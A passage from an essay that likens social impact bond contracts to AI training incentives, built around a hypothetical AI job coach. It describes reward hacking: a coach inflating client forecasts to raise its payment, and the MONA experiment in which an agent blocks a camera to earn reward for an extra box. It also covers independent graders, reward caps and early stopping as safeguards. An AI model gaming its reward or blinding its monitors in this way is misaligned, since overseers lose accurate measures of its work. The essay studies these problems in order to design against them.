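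That guarantee no longer holds if the office pays 40% of a forecast. The firm could then switch to something that costs nothing, raises the forecast above 60 and helps nobody. This is a strong theoretical reason to prefer realized outcomes when an agent can search widely, as long as the outcome measure is sound.

Finally, a firm can copy a model before any outcome arrives. A coach released in month 3 could advise clients in every office in the country for 21 months before the first result. If 100 human advisers each misjudge clients' prospects by about 5 percentage points, independently and in either direction, their errors mostly cancel, leaving an average error of about half a point. But if a model is 5 points too optimistic, 100 copies of it all make the same error, and the average stays at 5 points. Hadfield and Koh make a similar point about AI shoppers, whose mistakes distort prices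 less if the mistakes are independent and don't lean in one direction.

### The firm is an ordinary contractor

Payment per token rewards a firm for wordy answers, while a flat subscription rewards it for saving on computing. Immorlica and Talgam-Cohen cite complaints that Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, had got worse at complex engineering. Its creator, Boris Cherny, attributed the decline to letting the model decide how long to think and setting its default effort to medium. Immorlica and Talgam-Cohen treat this as preliminary evidence that AI agents maximize money. But Anthropic chose both settings, so the episode is better evidence about the company than about what the model was trying to do.

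A buyer often can't see which model a firm uses. *Adaptive Contracts for Cost-Effective AI Delegation* (2026) studies contracts that make it worthwhile for the firm to use the better one. Immorlica and Talgam-Cohen describe a test with data on three OpenAI models, in which the buyer sees an answer's length for free but pays for a closer check of its quality. Under the best contract, the buyer pays $0.03 for a long answer without checking it, but checks short answers and pays $0.47 for each good one. This left the buyer 14% better off than under the best simpler contract, which paid by length alone. The result depends on knowing how often each model writes long or good answers, and a real firm could learn to pad its answers.

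Even paying a contractor a simple share of the value can work. In *Contracting for LLM Delegation*, Sreenivas and Larson (2026) find that a contractor switches models once its share passes a threshold. In their simulations, learning programs played both buyer and contractor and settled close to the predicted terms.

A firm paid entirely in week 6 could save money by switching the job coach to a cheaper model in week 7. Payment for jobs at month 24 gives the firm a reason not to switch, if it expects to still be in business then.

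### Four contract safeguards and their counterparts in training

*Inside a Social Impact Bond Agreement* (Kohli, Besharov and Costa, 2012) contains draft terms for a programme for the long-term unemployed. Several of these terms have natural counterparts in the training of AI agents.

**Independent evaluator.** In the draft, the government appoints an assessor with the provider's consent, and the assessor decides whether the provider has achieved the outcomes. In training, the counterpart is a grader that the agent can't influence and that doesn't rely on the agent's own account. Liang and colleagues tested something close to this in a shopping simulator that didn't use the chatbot's words as input, and got good results. *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (Agarwal, Lin and colleagues, 2026) proposes training an auditor alongside the agent and choosing the rewards for both based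 on how they behave afterwards. This addresses the auditor's need for incentives, but an auditor trained with the agent is less independent than an outside assessor.

The draft defines the eligible cohort in advance, divides it into a programme group and a comparison group, and measures each year's intake separately. A developer can similarly fix the list of tasks and score every attempt, including refusals and errors. Cursor in effect tested this when it fixed a problem with Composer by counting broken tool calls as failures instead of discarding them. Unlike a contractor, a model can practise on the same cases until it memorizes the answers. Developers therefore need fresh cases for the final test, chosen by someone other than the agent.

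The draft has no payment cap, but Kohli and colleagues note that a government may want one to plan its spending. Training rewards cost nothing to issue, so the purpose of capping them would be to remove the gain from extreme scores. In *MONA*'s camera experiment, capping the reward at one box would have left the agent no reason to block the camera and push in a second. But a cap doesn't help when cheating is an easier way to reach it than doing the work well. If the office capped forecasts at 0.70, a coach could still gain by exaggerating a client's chances from 0.40 to 0.70. Jiayi Fu and colleagues tested bounded rewards in chatbot training in 2025 and found that they reduced reward hacking.

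The government can end the draft agreement early if it gives four months' notice and compensates the provider, and it can demand that harmful actions stop within two days. A developer can stop training a model at any time, owes it no compensation, and can go back to an earlier saved version. In 2022, Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton of OpenAI trained models against one reward model while a larger one represented human judgement. The smaller reward model's score kept rising after the larger one's had begun to fall, so stopping near the larger one's peak would have avoided the decline.

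They could find the peak because the second score was available immediately. The employment office would have to rely on an early check, such as a random sample of clients at month 6, and that check would gradually become less reliable as the office used it to choose among many versions of the coach. Stopping the training would also leave existing copies advising clients, so the contract with the firm should let the office order their removal.
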